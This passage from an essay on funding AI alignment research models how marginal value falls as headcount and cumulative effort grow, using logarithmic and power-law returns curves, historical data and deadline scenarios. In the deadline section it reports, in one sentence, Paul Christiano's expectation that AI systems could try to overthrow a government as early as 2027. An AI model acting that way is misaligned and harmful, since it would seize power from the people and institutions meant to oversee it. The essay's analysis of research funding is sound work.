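The two derivations imply different patterns of progress after the money is spent. For a single problem, the chance of success rises smoothly with planned spending, but the funder will later see either one jump in progress or none. For many problems, she should see roughly logarithmic progress, because many small jumps together approximate a smooth curve. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* thinks the second kind of problem is much rarer.

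A funder can choose between agendas using expected returns alone, as the first calculation assumed. But testing the theory requires a record of results, which an agenda focused on a single problem can't supply. Five years without a result on heuristic explanations would be consistent with logarithmic expected returns, but also with an agenda that was never going to work.

Another commenter under the same post considered the record of alignment research as a whole. He supposed that 20 researchers had worked 20 hours a week for five years, or 100,000 hours in total, and noted that they had reached no consensus on a solution. On the single-problem model, this means the difficulty exceeds 100,000 hours. This rules out little, because at its 2025 headcount of about 600 FTEs, the field works that many hours in about a month.

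### Evidence from other fields

If returns are logarithmic, as the many-problems derivation implies, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make linear progress over time, because each year adds the same fraction of a doubling. People can look for this pattern in historical data. Cotton-Barratt gives an example from medicine with round numbers. If research spending grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 percent increase adds 0.6 months. On the same figures, a doubling would add about 14 months.

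#### First-rate discoveries

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reasoned in the opposite direction in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. He observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and concluded that returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt says he came across Rescher's work only after his own model had predicted the pattern, which makes the agreement a little more impressive than if he had built the model to fit.

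Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It held except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law seemed to fit better, meaning that marginal value fell more slowly. Even in the mature phases, the ratio of returns to investment fluctuated strongly. He measured returns by the number of first-rate contributors, which is at best a proxy for progress. When he looked instead at new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, he found constant or increasing returns.

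So the shape of the curve depends on what the historian counts. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reports a similar case from agriculture, where crop research grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1 percent a year. If progress is measured as percentage growth in yields, it was steady while research inputs grew exponentially, as the logarithmic law predicts. But growth of 1 percent a year compounds, so output in bushels also grew exponentially, and its relationship to research effort is a power law.

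A reader in the discussion *constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs* also pointed out that such examples show only that inputs grow faster than outputs, which many curves besides a logarithm would produce. In his example, each hour of work closes a fixed fraction of the distance to a ceiling. A historian would need a long, clean data series to tell that curve from a logarithm.

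The evidence is even thinner for alignment. The technical field's headcount doubled only once between 2022 and 2025, which is too little growth to fit a curve to. There is also no agreed list of first-rate discoveries to plot against headcount.

#### Drug approvals

The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly constant while spending on research has grown exponentially. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Drug discovery is the best-measured of the cases, and it resembles the many-problems model because it has thousands of separate targets, some much harder than others.

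Cotton-Barratt himself says it is unclear whether the depletion of low-hanging fruit explains all of the decline. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a paper on drug discovery, is more critical. It objects that people who give this explanation rarely define the fruit and may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. An effective existing drug also makes the next one less valuable without making it harder to find, so returns can fall even if discovery gets no harder. And the explanation risks being circular, since the only measure of how hard the remaining drugs are to find is how much the industry spends to find them. The paper suggests that the industry may instead have run out of laboratory models that predicted well how patients would respond.

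Arguments about alignment agendas can be circular in the same way. Someone who sees little progress from a crowded agenda can always say that its easy results are gone, even if the real problem is a bad method.

Approval counts also weight every drug equally. In an interview quoted in *Cancer medicines*, Scannell described returns in the industry as "stochastic and skewed", with a disproportionate share of profits coming from a few very big drugs. If health benefits are as skewed as profits, drug discovery violates the assumption that no single discovery dominates, and the neat curve results partly from counting every drug equally.

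#### Experience curves and conjectures

In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut unit costs by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt derives this from logarithmic returns with two extra assumptions: that effort spent on learning to be efficient is proportional to production, and that improvements multiply, so two improvements that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Both assumptions are plausible, but because the derivation depends on them, the manufacturing pattern is weaker evidence for logarithmic returns than it first appears. Manufacturing is also very different from alignment research, since a factory makes the same product millions of times and can tell immediately whether a new method is cheaper.

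A footnote to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* cites a closer match, data in which a roughly constant percentage of mathematical conjectures are proved each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. Conjectures are one-off problems of unknown difficulty, like the central questions of heuristic explanations. But mathematicians select conjectures they can state precisely, whereas much of alignment research consists of trying to state the problem.

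### Where the argument stops working

Cotton-Barratt says explicitly that the logarithm approximates returns in the middle of a field's life. Near the end, researchers run out of problems, and returns may be lower than the law predicts. No alignment agenda seems close to this point, though one with a narrow enough aim could reach it.

The logarithm fails at the start for a simpler reason. As N approaches zero, V × k / N goes to infinity, so the first hour of work on any problem would be worth more than any later amount of work. In the 100-problem test, where researchers take the easiest problems first, the formula predicts that after 5 units of effort, another unit will solve four problems. It actually solves 0.8 of one, because even the easiest problem takes a full unit. If a unit stood for one researcher-year, and the two agendas in the running example had spent 3.2 and 141 units on lists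 like this one, the gap in marginal value between them would be about 7-fold instead of 45-fold. Researchers who worked on all 100 problems at once would solve none until they had spent 100 units.

It can also be hard to spend money in the early phase. A commenter under the same Forum post had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for grants and found no organisations working on it. He added that extreme neglect may be a sign that something blocks progress.

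When one discovery is worth far more than all the others, the many-problems derivation no longer applies. Cotton-Barratt then advises going back to the single-problem model or combining the two models.

Finally, the logarithmic model fails when we already know roughly how hard a problem is. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, but as another commenter observed, it was clear that going from $1 million to $2 million would not give an appreciable chance of success, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would. Developing and distributing a vaccine for billions of people has a known minimum cost. More generally, Cotton-Barratt notes that if part of a task predictably takes 1,000 units, the total difficulty must be at least 1,000 and may well be only slightly more. Conversely, if a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, probability is concentrated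 around that figure, because researchers can always fall back on that method. Guaranteed-safe AI may have a minimum difficulty of the first kind, because someone has to write a formal safety specification however clever the rest of the method is.

### An agenda of five people

The heuristic explanations agenda has roughly five people and is clearly at an early stage. It also looks more like one problem than many, because both of the uses its researchers have in mind depend on finding a workable kind of formal explanation. If they don't find one, their smaller results would be worth much less. The records of drug approvals and first-rate discoveries therefore have little bearing on this agenda, and the support for logarithmic returns has to come from the single-problem derivation.

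That derivation applies only above a, the lowest plausible difficulty. If the funder is sure that the problem needs at least 50 researcher-years and the group has spent 15, the next researcher-year has no chance of solving it. That year can still be valuable, because the first 50 have to be done before the problem can be solved and early work sometimes attracts later money. But its value depends on whether others will carry on, which is hard to judge from the number of people already working on the problem.

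Other five-person agendas might involve building a dataset or running a planned series of experiments, where the group has a fair idea of how long each will take. The structure of the problem is known, so returns are probably close to linear until the planned work is done.

The commenter who raised the vaccine example called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who has no better information. Many people use it that way, including Coefficient Giving, which has written that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default and cited Cotton-Barratt's model. This default suits a funder who is comparing 70 agendas and can't study each one. But the five people working on a small agenda know much more about it than the funder does. If they can tell the funder that the next two years consist of twelve experiments of about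 two months each, and that they have staff for only six, then the value of a newcomer is the value of the experiments the newcomer would add, and there is no reason to divide by five.

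## Other returns curves and how much they change the answer

A funder may think that crowding lowers an agenda's marginal value, but by less than the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt defends would imply. She can then divide by a smaller power of the headcount. The usual family of curves sets

**marginal value = A × N^(−η)**

where A is a constant that sets the overall level and η, the Greek letter eta, is the returns exponent. With η = 0, returns are linear and the thousandth researcher adds as much as the first. With η = 0.5, total progress grows with the square root of effort. With η = 1, it grows with the logarithm, and A is the V × k of the first calculation. An exponent above 1 means that total progress levels off towards a ceiling however many people join.

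Economists call these curves isoelastic because 1 percent more effort lowers marginal value by about η percent, whatever the agenda's size. Each doubling of effort cuts marginal value by 50 percent at η = 1, by 29 percent at 0.5 and by nothing at 0. For exponents below 1, the next researcher is worth (1 − η) times the average of everyone so far. At 0.5, a funder who knew what an agenda's staff had achieved on average could halve that to get the next researcher's value.

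### The running example under three exponents

If A and η are the same for two agendas, their marginal values differ by a factor of the ratio of their headcounts raised to the power η. Reverse engineering has 44.7 times the staff of heuristic explanations. The table sets the value of one more researcher on reverse engineering at 1 in every column. The third exponent, 0.375, comes from global health.

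| Agenda | N | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 141 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse coding | 71 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data attribution | 42 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 32 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Heuristic explanations | 3.2 | 45 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

The order is the same in every column, and would be the same for any exponent above zero. But the smaller gaps are much easier to overturn. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the 45-fold lead of heuristic explanations came to 3.3 points. A 6.7-fold lead is 1.7 points and a 4.2-fold lead is 1.2, and both count as close calls.

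Suppose a funder thinks that, if the two agendas had equal staff, a researcher on reverse engineering would do ten times as much good as one on heuristic explanations. At η = 1 she should prefer heuristic explanations, by 4.5 to 1. At η = 0.5 she should prefer reverse engineering, by 1.5 to 1. Her preference switches at η = ln 10 / ln 44.7, or about 0.61.

The exponent matters only when the funder assumes the two agendas share a curve. She could instead ask the people on each agenda how much of their problem a doubling of the present staff would solve. If both groups said 10 percent, the gap would be 45-fold whatever the exponent, because their estimates would already reflect the shape of the curve at the present headcount.

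She can use this to test an exponent. Under a shared square-root curve, doubling the number of people on each agenda solves 6.7 times as large a share of reverse engineering as of heuristic explanations, for example 10 percent against 1.5 percent. That ratio may seem plausible to someone who thinks three more people would make little progress on a problem as hard as heuristic explanations, but someone who thinks doubling a tiny group achieves about as much as doubling a large one should stay close to η = 1.

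### Where the exponents come from

#### Pareto-distributed opportunities

Curves of this family arise when a few opportunities are far better than the rest. Suppose a funder ranks every project she could pay for by the good it does per dollar, and funds them from the top down. Let E(x) be the money she can spend on projects that do at least x units of good per dollar, as a share of what the whole list could absorb. If the money available at each level of cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution, then

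E(x) = (x_min / x)^α

where x_min is the good per dollar of the worst project on the list and α is a constant. Solving for x gives the good done by the next dollar after she has spent E:

x = x_min × E^(−1/α)

This is the isoelastic curve, with η = 1/α. The exponent depends on how much more she could fund if she lowered her standards. Halving the minimum good per dollar multiplies the money she can spend by 2^α. If the total doubles, the curve is logarithmic, as before. If it quadruples, η is 0.5, and if it grows slightly more than sixfold, η is about 0.375.

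A grantmaker can estimate η this way from her own records. If she has $10 million of proposals above her usual bar and $40 million above half that bar, her η is about 0.5. This assumes she can rank proposals correctly, which is hard in research. Ranking mistakes spread good projects through the list, so her actual returns curve is flatter than the estimated one.

When η is 1 or more, the formula implies that the average project on the list does infinite good per dollar. That is impossible for a real list, so the formula fails at very low levels of effort, as the logarithm does.

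#### Values from global health

The exponent of 0.375 comes from a 2021 estimate by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It describes the opportunities open to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations Open Philanthropy helps to fund. At that exponent, doubling the money reduces marginal cost-effectiveness by 23 percent. GiveWell had found about $210 million of opportunities at least ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people. The curve implied about $380 million of opportunities at least eight times as cost-effective as cash, and GiveWell expected roughly $400 million. Open Philanthropy had fitted the exponent to GiveWell's own projections, which GiveWell considered quite uncertain, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the curve than it looks.

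Open Philanthropy did not extend the figure to research. It expected returns to fall more steeply in research and advocacy, which depend on people, than in GiveWell's charities, which mostly buy and distribute commodities such as vitamin A supplements. Its starting assumption for people-intensive work was closer to logarithmic returns. Alignment research is extremely people-intensive, so by this reasoning its exponent should be nearer to 1 than to 0.375.

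The 0.375 also describes a whole portfolio, and returns to a portfolio diminish more slowly than returns to its individual agendas. Assume logarithmic returns in each of the five agendas, with V and k as in the first calculation. If a funder adds researchers one at a time, always where the next one adds the most value, the first 28 go to heuristic explanations, until its headcount matches that of guaranteed-safe AI and one more person is worth 4.6 units. After about 112 newcomers, spread over three agendas, one more is worth 2.3 units. Quadrupling the number of newcomers therefore halves the marginal value, as it would with an exponent of 0.5, even though each agenda has an exponent of 1. This happens because the funder can add researchers to other agendas once they become equally attractive.

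A funder who is planning her total budget can therefore reasonably use a lower exponent than one who is comparing two agendas.

#### Values closer to research

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) quotes an intuition of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that giving ten times as much would accomplish about twice as much. If that held at every scale, total impact would grow as the 0.3 power of funding, and η would be 0.7. The gap between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering would then be 14-fold. Karnofsky meant the remark only for the range of funding he was considering, so it only weakly supports using 0.7 across a 45-fold difference in headcount.

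*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* found that the square root fitted the early phases of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics better than the logarithm did. Most alignment agendas are young, so this is perhaps the most relevant of the historical results. But in that paper, the number of first-rate results is the square root of a field's total output, so a field with 10,000 results would have about 100 first-rate ones. This gives η = 0.5 for effort only if total output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. If output grew as the 0.8 power of headcount, first-rate results would grow as the 0.4 power, and η would be 0.6.

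For a single research agenda, then, these sources point to an exponent somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

### Curves that rise before they fall

With any exponent above zero, each researcher adds less than the one before, but in some kinds of work each early addition adds more. Feng, in a critique of neglectedness, gives three reasons: a technology or standard can become more valuable as more people adopt it, a project can need a large investment before it produces anything, and people get better at the work as they gain experience. Diminishing returns fit projects such as handing out bed nets, where each net helps whether or not anyone hands out another. Feng thinks most real projects follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and a mature phase.

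Feng's main example is solar power. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, yet solar still supplies only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. Feng argues that a funder who followed neglectedness would turn to something like geothermal energy, just as solar was entering its phase of fastest growth. The figures show that there is plenty left to build, but not that the next dollar does more good than the last, which is what increasing returns would require. Falling average costs wouldn't show this either, because a product's average cost can fall for years just from the manufacturer spreading a fixed cost over more units.

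#### Shared tools

Similar effects occur in alignment agendas, where some newcomers build software or datasets that make everyone else on the agenda faster. A tool that makes each person 10 percent more productive is equivalent to 10 percent more staff. With logarithmic returns, it is worth V × k × ln(1.1), or about 14 units, whether the agenda has 141 people or three.

A toolmaker on reverse engineering would therefore be worth about 14 ordinary newcomers to that agenda. The 45-fold gap disappears for her, because it applies only to people who add their own labour. If researchers on other agendas also use the tool, and the funder counts those benefits as part of the large agenda's importance, she does more good there than in the small one.

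#### Minimum team size

*Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used a survey of German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns to scale over some range of sizes and at least constant returns elsewhere. At least some of the groups would have benefited from growing.

That finding concerns groups, and an agenda can contain many of them. Reverse engineering could have 141 people and still consist mostly of undersized teams, in which case a newcomer might add the most by joining one of those teams. Heuristic explanations is closer to a single group, since most of its people work at the Alignment Research Center. If that group is below its best size, one more person there may add more than the average member does, and both the logarithm and the square root would underestimate that person's contribution.

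#### Thresholds

A threshold can also make one more researcher worth nothing. Suppose ten people have to build and maintain shared software before anyone can run an experiment on heuristic explanations. Each doubling of the researchers beyond those ten, starting from one, then solves another 10 percent of the problem. With 3.2 people, the agenda makes no progress, and adding a fourth or fifth would change nothing.

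Fourteen newcomers would bring the total to 17.2, leaving 7.2 for research after the 10 needed for the software. Those 7.2 would solve about 28 percent of the problem, worth 284 units, or 20 per newcomer. The next fourteen people on reverse engineering would be worth about 1 unit each. A funder who could pay for fourteen people should still choose heuristic explanations, but one who could pay for only five should choose reverse engineering. A funder who placed people one at a time, each where that person would add the most, would never choose heuristic explanations.

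Some problems yield almost nothing until every part of the solution is in place. If such a problem needs a known amount of work, every hour up to the end is equally necessary, so early hours should get no more credit than late ones. Returns are then best treated as linear, and headcount is relevant to the value of joining only as a sign of how much work remains.

#### How uncertainty smooths a threshold

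The usual reply is that funders seldom know where a threshold lies. The Centre for Effective Altruism points out that expected returns can diminish even when true returns increase over some intervals. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem of unknown difficulty is an extreme case of a threshold, because effort achieves nothing until it reaches the difficulty, D. Its expected returns are still logarithmic.

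Whether the smoothing works depends on how uncertain the funder is. Suppose her best guess is that an agenda needs 30 people before it produces anything, and that her probabilities form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the next person will be the one who crosses the threshold is highest at a headcount of

30 × e^(−s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the threshold. If she gives about a two-thirds chance to its being within a factor of three of her guess, from 10 to 90 people, the chance peaks at about 9 people. For an agenda of three, expected returns are still increasing. If the same two-thirds chance covers a factor of ten, from 3 to 300 people, the peak falls below one person, and expected returns diminish for any agenda that exists.

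The reply therefore works well for open-ended research, where reasonable estimates of difficulty span several orders of magnitude. It is weak when researchers can say what they lack, such as an engineer to maintain their code or enough computing power for a particular experiment. A funder who has spoken to the group may know that it is just short of a threshold, and should then ignore the smooth curve.

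### What economists have measured

Economists estimate the returns to research in order to explain economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods, most of which start from an equation known as the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology or productivity (unrelated to the constant A above), I is research input per year, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of having more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because people duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If the exponent β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year.

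Erdil and colleagues describe two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. The other found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, which suggests that it is hard to speed up research by having more people work in parallel.

#### What duplication does to a ranking

Duplication changes the gap between agendas less than one might expect. Suppose that N researchers working in parallel do the work of N^λ researchers who never duplicate anything. With logarithmic returns, the share solved depends on ln(N^λ), which is λ × ln N, so the marginal value of a researcher is λ × V × k / N. Every agenda's figure falls by the same factor, and the 45-fold gap remains. With any other exponent, duplication changes η to

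1 − λ × (1 − η)

If λ were 0.5, for illustration, a square-root curve would become one with an exponent of 0.75, and the gap between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering would grow from 6.7-fold to 17-fold. Linear returns would become square-root returns. Strong duplication therefore pushes every exponent below 1 towards 1, which strengthens the case for neglected agendas.

#### Ideas getting harder to find

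The effect of β depends on how people measure progress. If λ is 1, the equation implies that in the long run A grows as the 1/β power of all the effort spent so far. With β = 2, A grows as the square root of that effort, so η is 0.5. In a steadily growing field, for example, technology would improve by 3 percent a year while research input grew by 6 percent. But if a funder values every percentage improvement in A equally, η is 1 whatever β is. Soybean yields likewise fit the logarithmic law when historians measure them by percentage growth.

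Erdil and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether to use a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. Chip efficiency can at least be based on a physical quantity, but anyone measuring progress on an alignment agenda first has to decide whether going from explaining 1 percent of a model's behaviour to explaining 2 percent is worth as much as going from 50 to 51 percent, or from 50 to 100.

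#### Problems with the data

Researchers also have to choose what to count as input. For computer chess, they could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrow count can grow much faster in a young field because it starts from a lower base, which makes research look less productive. Counting researchers also leaves out growth in their computing power. If they count spending instead, a large increase may partly go to higher salaries, and the people it attracts may be less productive than those already there.

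Output is no easier to measure, because most measures of efficiency are modelled rather than observed directly. Total factor productivity, the usual measure for a whole economy, is the growth left over after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so it depends on how they estimate education or wages. An earlier study of whether ideas are getting harder to find dropped many possible cases, including the falling price of light, because its researchers could not match the output with the research behind it.

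The most discouraging result for estimating λ is that often no measure of research input beats a model in which research effort has no effect by a statistically significant margin. Erdil and colleagues say a useful measure should at least do that. Research effort surely does affect progress, so the data are probably too noisy to show it. But the same data can hardly distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

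None of these estimates uses data on AI safety. Erdil and colleagues' case studies cover productivity in the United States, computer chess and other software. Their simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. In technical AI safety, the headcount has doubled since 2022, so input has grown by about 26 percent a year, but there is no agreed measure of output. The exponent for an alignment agenda is therefore a judgement informed by other fields.

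### Choosing a curve and showing two

A funder who is comparing agendas can work through the following steps.

1. Ask the people on each agenda what the next few researchers would do. If the answer is a fixed programme of work, treat returns as linear until the programme is fully staffed.
2. Ask whether the agenda is short of something specific, such as a minimum team or a shared tool. If it is, estimate the value of the whole group of people needed to supply it, and divide by the size of that group.
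3. Otherwise, use η = 1 for the main estimate and 0.5 as the alternative. Lower values, such as GiveWell's 0.375, suit a whole portfolio better than one agenda.
4. Check what each exponent implies for a doubling of each agenda's present staff. If she already has separate estimates for those doublings, use them instead of a shared curve.
5. Report both gaps, which for the running example are 45-fold at η = 1 and 6.7-fold at 0.5, along with the difference in importance or tractability that would reverse the order under each.

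## Which effort to count: past, present or future

A returns curve plots progress on a problem against the total effort since work on it began. Arb Research's FTE figures cover a single year. A funder who divides by an annual headcount is using one year's effort in place of total effort, and her ranking of agendas is right only if the two are proportional across agendas.

Two agendas with the same headcount may not benefit equally from more work. Suppose each has 30 people. The older one has had 30 people for ten years, or 300 researcher-years in all. The younger one has grown steadily, doubling its staff every year, so its total is only about 43. If progress is logarithmic in total effort, the next researcher-year solves about seven times as large a share of the younger agenda's problem.

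If annual effort R has always grown at a constant rate, cumulative effort z is R / g, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At the field's recent pace of 26 percent a year, g is ln 1.26, or 0.23, so an agenda that had always grown at that pace would have a total of about 4.3 years of its present effort. If two agendas have always grown at the same constant rate, their headcounts are in the same ratio as their totals, and the funder can rank them by either.

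Marginal value also depends on what would happen without the newcomer. Other people might solve the problem a little later, or a deadline might pass before they do.

### Bringing a solution forward

Suppose researchers put 50 researcher-years a year into a problem that they will eventually solve. One extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by a fiftieth of a year, or about a week. If the solution does 1,000 units of good a year, having it a week sooner is worth 20 units.

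Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) turns this idea into a formula for problems that researchers may or may not solve. Let B be the yearly benefit of a solution, and p the chance that researchers find one by the time cumulative effort has grown from z to y. The derivation has three steps:

1. If the solution comes t years from now, annual effort will by then be R × e^(gt). The extra unit brings the solution forward by 1 / (R × e^(gt)) years, which is worth B times that.
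2. Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as annual effort, so it takes ln(y/z) / g years to get from z to y. With a log-uniform difficulty, each of those years has the same chance of success, p × g / ln(y/z).
3. Multiplying the chance by the benefit and adding up all the years gives p × B / (R × ln(y/z)), times a factor of (1 − z/y).

If y is 100 times z, the last factor is 0.99, and Cotton-Barratt leaves it out of the version he recommends for quick estimates:

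**p × B / (R × ln(y/z))**

The growth rate cancels out because it has two effects that offset each other exactly. With faster growth, researchers are more likely to find the solution in any given year, but each extra unit of effort brings it forward by less, because more people will be working on the problem by then.

This formula produced his estimate for nuclear fusion. He guessed that B would be $1,000 billion a year, a bit over 1 percent of the world economy. He gave a 50 percent chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it has so far, and ln 100 is about 4.6. With R at his adjusted figure of $5 billion a year, one more dollar is worth

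0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6) = $22

The estimate depends only weakly on how much spending success would take, which is the hardest input to guess. If success took 1,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, the estimate would fall to about $14.

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* adds that a solution should be plausible within a decade or two, even if unlikely. In the derivation, if fusion spending grew by 5 percent a year, the chance of success in the next 20 years would be only 11 percent, but those years would supply 62 percent of the $22. Someone who was sure nothing would work before 2050 should therefore expect much less than $22.

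The formula has the same form as V × k / N, where tractability k is p / ln(y/z), N is annual effort, and the yearly benefit B replaces V. So the figures in the running example still hold if the 1,000 units are the good done by having the solution one year sooner. A funder who uses annual headcounts this way doesn't need to know the agendas' growth rates, even if they differ, as long as each agenda has grown steadily and will continue to do so.

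#### What the formula assumes

If growth stops, the formula gives too low a value. With a constant staff of R, an extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year however late the solution comes, so the extra year is worth p × B / R. That is 4.6 times the formula's value when y is 100 times z. But a ten-year-old agenda with a constant staff would need 90 years to reach ten times its present total, and half of the value would come from solutions found later than that. Few funders would give full weight to solutions that late.

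Cotton-Barratt also assumes that the solution arrives all at once, and that other funders neither add nor withdraw money in response to the newcomer. He treats the funding assumption as a first approximation, since extra work can attract money by showing that an area is worthwhile, or put funders off by using up the best opportunities. Once the problem is solved, the extra dollar will have freed a dollar of someone else's money for other uses. He also calculated the value of that freed money, and thinks it rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

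A funder who pays for all the work on a problem should divide by cumulative effort, z, instead. She chooses whether to spend a dollar this year or next, and the total by the end of next year is the same either way. Spending now gives her only an extra k / z chance of having the solution a year early, worth k × B / z. In Cotton-Barratt's example, with interest at 3 percent and k at 1/15, she should keep bringing spending forward until the total to date is about twice the yearly benefit. When others are also paying, a newcomer's dollar stays in the total in every later year, and adding up k / z over those years, with z growing at rate g, gives k / R.

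### Working to a deadline

Many alignment researchers think that a solution will be useless if it arrives after someone has built an AI system that nobody can control. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, recently expressed this view. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research, and thinks that AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

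With a deadline in 2031, bringing a solution forward from 2040 to 2039 is worth nothing. Researchers gain only by solving more of the problem before the deadline. If X is all the effort that will have gone into the agenda by then, logarithmic returns give a total of V × k × ln X plus a constant, and the value of one more researcher-year is

**V × k / X**

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses the same rule, with a marginal chance of success proportional to 1/x, where x includes past work and the work of people who have not yet started. It doesn't matter when a researcher-year happens, because a newcomer who takes an easy result today leaves a harder one for whoever comes next.

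Suppose agenda A has 20 people and doubles its staff every year, while agenda B has 40 people and stays the same size. If A's staff grows continuously, then over the five years before the deadline A receives 20 × (2⁵ − 1) / ln 2, or about 894 researcher-years, and B receives 200.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| People today | 20 | 40 |
| Researcher-years over five years | 894 | 200 |
| Value of one more, using today's headcount | 7.2 units | 3.6 units |
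| Value of one more, using the five-year total | 0.16 units | 0.72 units |

*V = 1,000 units and k = 0.144 for both agendas (illustrative).*

Today's headcount favours A by two to one, and the five-year total favours B by about 4.5 to one.

The reversal happens only if the deadline is far enough away and A grows fast enough. If the deadline is less than about 22 months away, A still receives less effort than B and remains the better choice. If A grew by 26 percent a year, like the field as a whole, it would receive 188 researcher-years in five years, and the two agendas would be almost level. Counting past work also narrows the gap. If B has already had 40 people for ten years, its total by the deadline is 600 researcher-years, against 923 for A with its own past work included, and B's lead shrinks to 1.5 to one.

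In the running example, suppose the number of people working on heuristic explanations doubled every year for five years, from 3.2 to about 100, while the number working on reverse engineering stayed at 141. Heuristic explanations would receive 141 researcher-years over that time and reverse engineering 707, so the 45-fold gap would shrink to fivefold. Small agendas can double more easily than large ones, because three more people are easier to find than 141. Counting only today's staff will therefore tend to exaggerate how neglected small agendas are.

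#### Uncertain deadlines and uncertain growth

A funder who doesn't know the deadline should average the marginal values over the possible dates, which means averaging 1/X rather than X. Suppose the deadline for A and B is equally likely to be two or eight years away. A's total would be 87 researcher-years in the short case and 7,358 in the long one, and B's would be 80 and 320. Averaging 1/X makes a researcher-year on B worth 1.3 times as much as one on A, while averaging X first would make it worth about 19 times as much. Most of the expected value comes from the short case, in which A has had little time to grow.

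Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to compare safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Five colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated that the later problem would receive 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30 times as much total effort. With median estimates throughout, extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though the early scenario was only 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But the highest estimate of effort was about 20 times the lowest, even among people who knew the subject and worked at the same institute.

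Forecasts for the whole field have done better over short periods. The model behind the 2022 headcount predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and the 2025 count was 604, though some of the difference comes from organisations that the earlier count had missed. Funding is more erratic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* puts the growth of effective altruist funding at roughly 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. Five more years at that rate would have meant nearly five times the money. However, one of the main funders the paper names, the FTX Foundation, lost its backing when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

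A funder can get a fair forecast of the effort going into a single agenda over the next year or two by asking the main organisations how many people they plan to hire and how much grant money they already have. The A-and-B reversal takes about that long to begin.

### Early work that changes later work

The formula V × k / X assumes that a researcher-year adds one researcher-year to the total, but early work can add far more if it attracts people. Cotton-Barratt also considers the opposite extreme, in which growth comes entirely from the work already done. A 1 percent increase in an agenda's total today then makes it 1 percent larger at every later date, and the value of one more researcher-year is V × k divided by the effort so far.

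If agenda A has always doubled yearly, its total so far is 29 researcher-years. One more researcher-year raises that by 3.5 percent, and if the whole agenda stays 3.5 percent larger, it will have gained 32 researcher-years by the deadline. The newcomer's first year would then be worth 5 units instead of 0.16. For most newcomers, the value lies between these two figures, probably nearer the lower one, because much of an agenda's growth comes from new funding programmes and public alarm about AI, which would exist anyway.

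Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case for early work of this kind in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, when experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI. He thought an extra hour spent on movement building could produce a hundred hours of later labour. He also thought that specific research done decades in advance might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, since it could easily address the wrong risk or duplicate work that would have happened anyway. If the deadline is only a few years away, both of his arguments for postponing direct research are weaker, because recruits have less time to bring in others and researchers can see much more clearly what they have to solve.

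A reader of Ord's article also argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research. On this view, a good paper on a five-person agenda is both direct work and recruitment, so a funder should count the researchers it attracts as well as its result. For a small group, the recruitment might matter more.

#### Work that takes time however many people do it

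Ord's other reason for starting early is that some work has stages that people must finish in order, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. He calls the length of this sequence serial depth.

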